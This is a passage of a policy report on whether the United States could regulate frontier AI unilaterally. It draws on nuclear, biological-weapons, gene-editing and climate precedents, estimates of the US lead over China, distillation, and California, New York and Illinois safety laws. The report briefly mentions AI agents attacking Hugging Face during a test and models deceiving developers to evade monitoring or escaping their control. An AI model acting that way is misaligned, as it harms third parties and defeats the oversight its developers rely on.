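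Both governments had their own reasons for the cuts. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, write that Bush wanted to reduce a $200 billion budget deficit and that a Soviet official calculated Gorbachev's cuts would save 11 billion roubles. Moscow also feared losing control of its weapons. A group in Azerbaijan had already tried to seize some, according to Sokov and Potter (2018) in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*.

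The reductions were very large, though nobody outside the two governments knows their exact size. The United States had nearly 5,000 tactical nuclear weapons overseas in 1991, and its total tactical stockpile fell below 1,000 by the mid-1990s, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* (2017). Estimates of the Soviet stockpile ranged from 12,000 to nearly 21,700. Russia said in 2004 that it had cut its share by 75%, which would mean a cut of 9,000 weapons on the lowest estimate and about 16,000 on the highest. Sokov and Potter estimate that the two sides together cut 25,000 or more, and observe that no treaty has achieved deeper cuts.

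Neither side had declared how many warheads it had at the start or agreed to inspections, and they soon disagreed about what they had promised. Both had said they would move some warheads to "central storage". The Americans took this to mean depots far from the ships and aircraft that could carry the weapons, while the Russians meant any depot run by a particular department of their defence ministry, even one at a naval base. In 2004, Russia said it no longer considered itself bound, but in 2018 it said the pledges remained "fully relevant". Sokov and Potter believe that it kept reducing its stockpile in the meantime. Gorbachev had proposed a treaty with verification in 1991, but Washington was not ready to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union soon fell apart.

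A similar gesture had failed six years earlier. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, invited the United States to join him and renewed the offer several times, but President Reagan refused. The United States was developing a new generation of nuclear weapons, and Reagan complained that the Soviets had finished their own tests and wanted to keep the Americans from catching up. By 1991, both countries had largely completed their new weapons. Bidgood and Revill suggest that restraint by one side may be more workable once weapons development has levelled off, although they compare only three cases and warn against generalising from them.

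On this point, AI in 2026 looks more like 1985. Capabilities are still rising quickly, so a country that holds back alone could lose a lot. Chinese state media also treated Amodei's call for a slowdown with much the same suspicion that Reagan's officials showed towards Gorbachev. A government can reduce that suspicion a little by how it makes its announcement. In 1991, Bush had a diplomat brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him before going on television. Gorbachev had given Reagan less notice in 1985, writing to him only a day before telling the world.

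The cuts of 1991 also owed something to treaties. In July of that year, after more than a decade of talks, the United States and the Soviet Union had signed START, which reduced their long-range nuclear weapons. The United States and China have no comparable agreement on AI. However, a large data centre is much easier to see than a warhead in a bunker, so each country could check whether the other had stopped building data centres, though it could not tell from the outside what models were being trained in existing ones.

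### Biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

Unverified promises can also fail completely. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered plans to dispose of American stocks and limited future research to defence. He gave up little. His scientific advisers considered the weapons slow, unreliable and unpredictable, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. American officials also worried about other countries acquiring biological weapons, which a 1964 CIA report had described as within reach of many less developed nations. The renunciation was therefore like the rule in the first table above that is worth adopting whatever the other side does.

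Nixon's decision seemed to work diplomatically. The Soviet Union had insisted on negotiating about chemical and biological weapons together, but it accepted a separate biological treaty in March 1971. That August, the American and Soviet governments submitted identical drafts, and countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Bidgood and Revill conclude that the decision helped build momentum for the treaty, which Britain had already proposed.

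The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet leaders signed the Convention and then expanded their biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

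This history counts equally against trusting another country's restraint without checking it and against a treaty that nobody can check. The United States destroyed its stocks in front of the press and invited the Soviet health minister to see a converted facility, but this openness did not solve the problem. A senior Russian scholar later said that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the Americans did.

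The United States did not fully keep its own promise either. The CIA secretly kept toxins and pathogens in breach of Nixon's policy, as a Senate committee revealed in 1975. *Hypocrisy about biological weapons*, a commentary in the newspaper Arab News, blames the White House for not supervising the Defense Department as it carried out the policy. National AI rules could have the same weakness if they covered companies but left military and intelligence agencies to police themselves.

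Frontier AI is harder to hide than a germ weapons laboratory, because it needs large data centres, while the laboratory can pass for a vaccine factory. The difference shrinks once a model is trained, because a copy of its weights is as easy to conceal as a vial of anthrax. The American renunciation of biological weapons is also a poor guide to how governments will treat AI with military uses. Nixon gave up a weapon that his advisers thought he did not need, and neither the American nor the Chinese government sees AI as unnecessary.

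### Gene editing in China

China's response to gene-edited babies is a clearer example of a state regulating for its own reasons. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment. A third edited child was born in 2019.

Guidelines that two Chinese ministries had issued in 2003 already forbade such pregnancies but set no criminal penalty. Prosecutors therefore charged He with practising medicine illegally, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, or about $430,000. China then passed a new Civil Code in 2020, which required research on human genes and embryos to respect health, ethics and the public interest. From March 2021, the criminal law made it an offence to implant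 a gene-edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the most serious cases.

China did not ask other countries for anything in return for its rules, and many already had similar ones. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis and colleagues, 2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none explicitly allowed it. A European treaty, the Oviedo Convention, also forbids the practice, but neither China nor the United States belongs to it. Since 2015, the US Congress has used its annual budget to stop regulators from considering such clinical trials.

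This is close to the "wide crop of local regulation" that Grace hoped for. It shows that China will restrict a technology even when its scientists are among the leaders in it, if misuse harms people in China and embarrasses the state. Misuse of AI can do both, so the same motive could lead China to regulate AI. But China gave up very little by banning edited babies, because they were not expected to bring profit or military advantage for decades, if ever. The criminal law also came only after three children had been born. Waiting for a first accident before making rules may be tolerable at that scale, but it is not when the accident could kill millions.

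### What climate policy shows about leakage

Unlike these cases, climate policy provides a good measure of leakage, because economists have long studied how much emissions rise abroad when some countries cut theirs.

Most estimates of leakage come from models of the world economy, which researchers run with and without a carbon price in certain countries. Leakage is the rise in emissions elsewhere divided by the fall in those countries. Emissions elsewhere rise mainly because foreign factories win business from those that pay the carbon price, and because lower demand for fossil fuels in the regulated countries makes these fuels cheaper for everyone else. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) gathered 310 estimates from 25 studies. Leakage was typically between 5% and 25%, with a mean of 14%. Charging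 imports for their carbon lowered the mean to 6%.

Estimates of carbon leakage depend heavily on the assumptions. Babiker (2005), in *Climate Change Policy, Market Structure, and Carbon Leakage*, modelled energy-intensive industries in which large producers have an advantage and can shift production abroad. He found leakage of up to 130%, a level at which the policy raises world emissions.

Other economists have studied what happened after governments acted. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, compared trade in industries with different emission costs and found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had caused leakage. But Aichele and Felbermayr (2015), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, found that countries with targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, increased the carbon contained in their imports from countries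 without targets by about 8%. The EU gave its exposed industries many free emission permits, which may be why so little production moved abroad.

The cheap rule in the earlier payoff example was worth adopting alone if leakage stayed below 50%, so it would still be worth adopting with leakage of 5% to 25%.

AI development could shift abroad in response to national rules more than carbon emissions have. A steel company needs years to build a plant abroad, but a developer can send a model's weights to another country in minutes, and researchers can move almost as easily as they change jobs. Data centres are much harder to move. Climate rules can also raise emissions elsewhere by reducing demand for fuel, which makes it cheaper for other countries. Similarly, if American developers bought fewer chips, more would be left for everyone else, although export controls would keep some of those chips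 from China.

The low estimates also come from fairly mild policies, such as a carbon price that adds a few percent to a factory's costs. They are weak evidence about a rule that stops a company from training its next model. The frontier AI industry has a few large companies and huge fixed costs, so it resembles the industries in Babiker's model more than it resembles ordinary manufacturing. Leakage well above 14% is therefore a serious possibility under strict limits on training.

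## How large the US lead is and what regulation would cost it

How much the United States would lose by regulating alone depends on how far ahead of China it is. It has several times as much compute as China, but its best models are only about half a year ahead. A rule that seems to give up very little of the lead when measured by compute can seem to give up much of it when measured by the best models.

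### Who has the compute

Estimates of the American advantage in AI compute range from about fivefold to 16-fold. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by the online journal Just Security, gives the United States 74% of the world's AI compute and China 14%. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, compares only the leading companies. It estimates that the American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad (ChinaTalk, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*).

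Much of China's compute also comes from American chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* forecasts that they will supply about two-thirds of it by the end of 2027, through purchases, smuggling and rental. The ratio of US to Chinese compute therefore depends heavily on American policy.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers disagree more about the US lead in models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk. Its measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many tests into a single score. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* covers a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, which compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier American ones on cyber tasks.

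That month the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* describes a joint US and British government assessment of the model's cyber capabilities. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) places Kimi K3 on Epoch's index and on a rival index from the company Artificial Analysis.

| Comparison | American lead | Reported by |
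|---|---|---|
| Chinese models on average, Epoch's index | About 7 months | ChinaTalk |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | NDTV |
| Kimi K3, cyber tasks | About 6 months | CFR |
| Kimi K3, Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months | *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* |
| Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* |

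The choice of tests explains much of the spread. Short programming problems and agent tasks, which a model carries out on its own, make up more than half the weight of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is good at both. Epoch's index accounts for how hard each test is, and Kimi K3 did worse on Epoch's difficult mathematics problems than an American model seven months older. Moonshot published results on 35 tests of its own choosing, none of which covered cyber or biological risks.

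Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, puts the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the Index concludes that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage. Earlier editions of the Index took this percentage from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena's scores work like chess ratings, so only the difference between two scores is meaningful. The best models score about 1,500, so a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, enough to win about 56% of votes. This lead is weak evidence of who is ahead on dangerous capabilities, because voters mostly ask everyday questions that weaker models can also answer well.

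Epoch measures the US lead from public release dates, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. For this reason, ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead.

All the figures in the table measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now, but a government that wants to slow down needs to know how long China will take to reach the current American level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates that, if past trends on Epoch's index continue, Chinese models will match Mythos in March 2027, give or take two or three months. That would be 11 months after Mythos was announced. A speaker on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) thought in July that a Chinese model of that quality might arrive very soon.

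The lead also fluctuates as companies release new models. Kimi K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index in July. By November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, although Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime. The same article puts the gap at up to nine months if American companies prevent distillation. Six or seven months is a fair central estimate for 2026, but some measures give two months and others twelve.

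### What light rules would cost

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, by Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the lightest safety rules would add about 1% to the cost of training an AI model. These rules require developers to publish their safety policies, test for dangerous capabilities and tell the government what they find. Alexander guesses that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that already run similar tests on public models, spend $5 million and $15 million a year, and he allows $25 million for a company to do the same work. That is about 0.1% of the cost of training a next-generation model, which may be $25 billion or more. He raises the estimate to 1% because people at AI companies told him that most of the real cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher. He adds another 1% for the rules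 that campaigners are likely to ask for next, such as outside audits.

Alexander assumes that the United States has ten times as much compute as China. If rules add 2% to the cost of training, the United States can still train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's. He thinks a tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of one to two years. If every doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead, the rules would shorten it by between three and six days.

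Selling advanced chips to China would shrink the US lead far more than regulation would. Alexander uses IFP's projections, in which large exports reduce the American advantage to about twofold. On the same scale, a lead of one to two years would shrink to between four and seven months. He finds it odd that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules support these exports while saying they fear losing to China.

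Alexander grants that much heavier rules would change the result. He imagines ten rules that each add 10% to the cost of training. Training would then cost twice as much, the advantage would fall to fivefold, and the United States would lose about 30% of its lead. But he also thinks that some safety rules could help it stay ahead. For example, requiring companies to protect their data centres makes it harder for Chinese spies to steal models.

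Rohit Krishnan, who writes Strange Loop Canon, agrees with most of these points but not with the conclusion. The 1–2% figure depends on a company keeping safety work separate from its other work, which he says no organisation can do. Each new requirement means more people to consult before acting, so the company tries fewer ideas. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of its 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, yet he believes it holds the business back by much more than that. He also wonders whether the young researchers AI companies compete for would want to work under more compliance rules.

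Alexander replied in the comments on Strange Loop Canon that he had already counted this friction by raising his estimate of the cost of testing from 0.1% to 1%, so adding more would count it twice. Krishnan responded that Alexander was treating friction as a tax, while Krishnan saw it as a limit on how fast a company can move. Krishnan accepted 1–2% as an estimate of the extra cost.

Whether regulation acts like a tax or a speed limit matters because lost speed accumulates. Over two years, a company that works 2% more slowly falls behind by about two weeks, while one that works 20% more slowly falls behind by nearly five months, which is most of the American lead. Neither Alexander nor Krishnan has evidence about which figure is closer to the truth. Alexander relies on what a few people at AI companies told him, and Krishnan's Facebook example compares a count of employees with an impression.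 Another commenter said that the leading companies already do almost everything on Alexander's list voluntarily. If so, making it compulsory would slow them very little, but it would also add little safety except at companies that do less.

A rule can also delay a model's release without delaying work on the next one. Pre-release testing does this if the developer can use the model internally during the tests. ChinaTalk argues that such a rule may not narrow the real gap. Suppose learning from American models saves Chinese companies about six months. If American companies hold their models back six months longer, Chinese companies must wait about six months longer to learn from them. The gap between the models on sale would probably still narrow at first, since Chinese developers could keep learning from American models already released.

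### What slowing down would cost

Pacing is different because it is meant to slow AI down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps. Leading companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law would otherwise prevent this. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has committed only to the first step.

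Qian quotes Amodei as saying that the second step, pacing among democracies, "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If the democracies slow down by more than that lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, but the lead is six or seven months. By that limit, even one extra year seems out of reach unless China slows down too.

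Regulation in the United States might also slow China, if Chinese progress depends on American models. Suppose the United States is *L* months ahead and both countries have been advancing at the same speed. A rule then cuts American progress to a fraction *s* of its former rate. A share *d* of Chinese progress depends on American models and slows in proportion, while the rest continues as before. Each month, the United States makes as much progress as it used to make in *s* months, and China makes as much as it used to make in (1 − *d*) + *ds* months. The lead therefore shrinks by (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*) months every month and lasts *L*/((1 − *d*)(1 − *s*)) months.

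With a lead of six months, the formula gives these results:

| Months until China catches up | *d* = 0 | *d* = 0.25 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US progress 20% slower (*s* = 0.8) | 30 | 40 | 60 | 120 |
| US progress at half speed (*s* = 0.5) | 12 | 16 | 24 | 48 |
| US progress stops (*s* = 0) | 6 | 8 | 12 | 24 |

If the United States halves its speed, its lead lasts 12 months when none of China's progress depends on American models and 24 months when half of it does.

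A gentler slowdown lasts longer but gains no more time in total. When China catches up, American progress is *L*/(1 − *d*) months behind where it would have been, whatever the value of *s*. That delay is six months if *d* is 0 and 12 months if *d* is 0.5. The United States could therefore gain Amodei's first extra year without losing its lead only if at least half of Chinese progress depended on American models. Gaining two years would require at least three-quarters.

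The formula probably overstates how long the lead would last. Chinese companies would not slow down as soon as American companies did, because they would still have recent American models to learn from. If it took six months for them to slow down, a lead that lasts 24 months under the formula would last 18. Chinese companies should also depend less on American models as the gap closes, since they can learn less from models that are only slightly better than their own. If the true lead is three months, every figure in the table halves.

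However, a rule that limits compute may slow research by a smaller proportion than it cuts compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese one, but that this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast. By the same relationship, halving a laboratory's research compute would slow its research by about 30%, and a six-month lead would last 20 months even if China were fully independent.

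Parrack adds that even if Chinese models became as good as American ones, the United States could still run about nine times as much AI as China. Running more copies of a model would help in the economy and in defending computer systems, but would help less against a danger that needs only one capable model, such as the design of a pathogen.

He also doubts that pacing would slow development much. By October 2026, OpenAI had lost weeks or months to failed training runs, pauses and a cancelled release, and he thinks a steadier pace might have avoided some of these delays. That is plausible, but a company can't know in advance which delays a steadier pace would prevent.

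### How much Chinese progress depends on American models

The best estimate of dependence comes from comparing the US lead in compute with its lead in model quality. IFP calculates from past trends that a 16-fold advantage in compute should put American companies about 13 months ahead. The observed gap is about half that, and IFP attributes the missing 6.5 months to distillation. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Both estimates suggest a *d* of roughly one half.

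ChinaTalk thinks the true figure is somewhat higher, because followers benefit from more than distillation. Chinese companies can also wait until specialised training data becomes cheaper, read about new methods or steal secrets. Knowing that something is possible often helps a great deal too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, from limited public information within seven months of its release.

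IFP had little direct evidence. It relied partly on experiments by DeepSeek, which trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. This shows that distillation can work very well, but because the more powerful model was Chinese, it doesn't show how much Chinese companies have gained from American models.

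IFP's estimate is also hard to convert into a value of *d*, because it measures how many months China has gained so far, whereas *d* describes how fast China would advance from here. If American progress stopped, Chinese companies might build on what they had already copied and catch up in 6.5 months, but they would need up to 13 if they had to wait until their own compute could support the next advance.

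Evidence about the scale of copying is better. In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026) described a report by Anthropic that three Chinese companies had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. By September, Anthropic was reporting more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months. These counts indicate the companies' effort but don't measure how much they benefited. They also come from Anthropic, a competitor that wants the government to act against distillation.

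About 13 million of the first 16 million exchanges came from one company, MiniMax, which focused on getting models to write software on their own. ChinaTalk thinks software is where China has borrowed most and is closest to the Americans. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* likewise finds large gains in some skills and much more routine uses elsewhere. A single value of *d* doesn't capture these differences. Slower American progress might hold China back in software, which matters for AI that helps build AI, but much less in other fields.

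*America First*, an essay published soon after the release of Kimi K3, draws the boldest conclusion from such evidence. People who oppose slowing down often say both that China will overtake the United States and that Chinese companies advance by copying American models, two claims the essay finds hard to reconcile. If Chinese progress follows American progress, pacing in the United States alone might slow AI almost everywhere, and no treaty would be needed. The essay's evidence is mainly a few social media posts and one researcher's rough estimate of where Kimi K3's abilities came from. It acknowledges that all this is speculation and calls for measurements of how much of each foreign model derives from American ones.

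Other evidence suggests that Chinese companies could manage without distillation. DeepSeek invented efficient methods of its own. The founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he argued that copying Claude, Anthropic's model, could close the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. If other companies follow his example, *d* will fall. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict it.

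A better test began in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that the amount of data distillers collect has fallen by 90–99%. If half of Chinese progress depends on American models, and the measures hold, Chinese models should fall further behind over the following year. Reports from November that the gap might reach nine months fit this prediction. But the US government made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips at about the same time as Anthropic and OpenAI acted, so either change could explain a wider gap.

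So *d* is probably above zero, and one half is a reasonable guess, but no one has measured it. If a government relied on that guess and planned to run at half speed for two years, China could catch up after one year.

### Whether any lead would feel large enough

Qian doubts that better measurements would settle the matter and sees the fear of China as more psychological than technical. Like the people Qian questioned in Washington, Amodei wants a lead "as large as possible" to make room for slower progress. But whenever US models look safely ahead, people find some other Chinese advantage to worry about, so they can always use "get ahead first" as an argument against regulation.

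Qian examines talent, electricity and data, among other advantages. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China's larger electricity supply goes mostly to industry. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, so companies in both countries train on largely the same material. These answers are convincing for the next year or two, which is the period that matters for pacing, but less so for the 2030s, when China may be making enough good chips of its own.

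The history of the lead supports Qian. In 2023, when Toner, Xiao and Ding estimated that Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind, the fear of losing to China was already a common argument against regulation. The lead was then about four times as large as in 2026, but it was evidently still too small for the people who made that argument. In the summer of 2026, many Americans in the field believed that the United States was pulling further ahead. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3, and ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* reported that everyone in the American AI community was "a little bit afraid".

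People also draw opposite conclusions from similar estimates of the lead. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, said in June that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, and took this to mean that every month matters. ChinaTalk concludes from a similar figure that the United States has enough of a lead to slow down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins". Someone who believes that would not consider any lead large enough to justify slowing down.

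But opinion can shift even when the lead does not grow. In September 2026, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all supported pacing, though the United States was still only months ahead. Amodei says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July. This fits Qian's view that the size of the lead is not decisive, and counts against the prediction that "get ahead first" will block regulation for good, because enough evidence of danger can outweigh the fear of China.

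Amodei's limit also works with a lead of any size. A country that is six months ahead may slow down by six months, and one that is three months ahead by three. But supporters and opponents of slowing down must agree on how to measure the lead, and estimates of the US lead over Kimi K3 alone range from about six weeks to six months. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the lead should cover and how long it should last. A pacing law could answer him by specifying in advance the test to be used and the gap at which American companies could return to full speed, so that opponents would have to argue about a particular number.

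## What US rules now require of frontier developers

As of December 2026, no American law limits how fast a company may develop AI or requires it to get a regulator's approval before releasing a frontier model. Congress has not passed a law on frontier safety. The binding rules come from California, New York and Illinois, which require frontier developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. The federal government relies on voluntary testing and a voluntary accord, and has tried to discourage states from regulating.

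### Whom the state laws cover

California acted first, enacting Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

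All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 calculations a second, would take nearly four months to do this. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above the same threshold. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

The compute count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first training run, according to the text of SB 53 in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The states have therefore avoided the weakness of a rule that covers only pre-training. Distillation, in which a new model learns from a stronger model's answers, may be a larger gap. The definition does not mention the stronger model's compute, so a distilled model could be very capable and still fall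 below the threshold.

The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. An earlier version of SB 53 set this threshold at $100 million, but lawmakers raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells very little therefore has only the lighter duties, however capable its models are. It must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But under all three laws, only large developers can be fined for breaking these duties. Lawmakers acknowledged in SB 53's opening findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another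 law.

None of the laws is limited to companies headquartered in the state that passed it. The RAISE Act covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. SB 53 has no express geographical limit, so it may reach developers outside California.

### What the developers must do

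| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in January 2027, safety framework and audits in January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
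| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
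| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Who can seek these fines | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

The New York entries come from the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois entries come from the engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version the legislature printed before final passage.

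The main duty in each law is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. A large developer must explain how it decides that a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, what precautions it then takes, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. The laws list ten such topics, but they do not set the thresholds or the precautions. A company might say it will withhold any model that gives substantial help in making a pathogen, or it might set a much higher threshold for withholding a model. Either would satisfy the law if the company followed its framework. It may also change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

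These laws therefore turn a company's own promises into legal duties. This helps when competition tempts a company to drop its precautions quietly, because it would have to do so publicly. But the laws do not stop all the companies from weakening their frameworks one after another, each citing competition.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* and the other two laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The laws do little to regulate military AI because the definition excludes lawful activity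 of the federal government, and SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

Developers must report on risks from models that they use only internally, which would include a model such as Mythos in the weeks before its announcement. The company sends the state a summary of its own assessments, which the state keeps confidential. The company publishes a report only when it makes the model available to outsiders, and it may remove trade secrets and material that could endanger security from that report.

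The duty to report incidents is narrow. Developers must report losing control of a model only if this causes death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. If a spy copied a model's weights, the company would not have to report the theft under these laws unless someone was hurt as a result. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Whether OpenAI had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably have depended on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. Regulators will therefore hear about only some near misses. The public will learn even less, because the states keep individual reports confidential and publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in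 Illinois.

### Whistleblowers, audits and fines

In California and Illinois, a developer may not punish certain employees for telling the authorities about a serious danger or a breach of the law. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Other staff can still rely on each state's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to directors every quarter. California's SB 53 and the Illinois law both require this channel, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents it as an advance on California.

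SB 53 also lets employees sue over retaliation. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, only California's attorney general can seek fines under the law, and the New York and Illinois Acts expressly rule out private lawsuits.

Illinois went further on audits by requiring each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The audit covers whether the developer has followed its framework and met its publication duties, not whether its models are safe, so a developer that followed a weak framework could still receive a clean report.

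California's lawmakers planned audits starting in 2030 but dropped them before passing SB 53. They returned to outside checks in September 2026 with two other bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. As first written in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors.

The fines are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.004% of the $25 billion that a next-generation model may cost to train. New York's law at first allowed fines ten times as large, up to $30 million for a repeat violation, but an amendment in March 2026 lowered the limits, as Morrison Foerster notes. New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without registering. This requirement is weaker than a licence, because registration consists mainly of giving names, addresses, owners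 and contacts. The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees.

Companies may still comply for other reasons. A finding that a company had lied about catastrophic risk would alarm its customers, investors and staff. But if a safety measure would delay a company by months against a rival, a $3 million fine is unlikely to determine whether the company adopts it.

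### The federal orders and the accord

The Trump administration first tried to stop these laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, proposed a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws.

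None of these steps cancels a state law. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties advocacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to displace state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). By the end of November, no court had ruled on the question.

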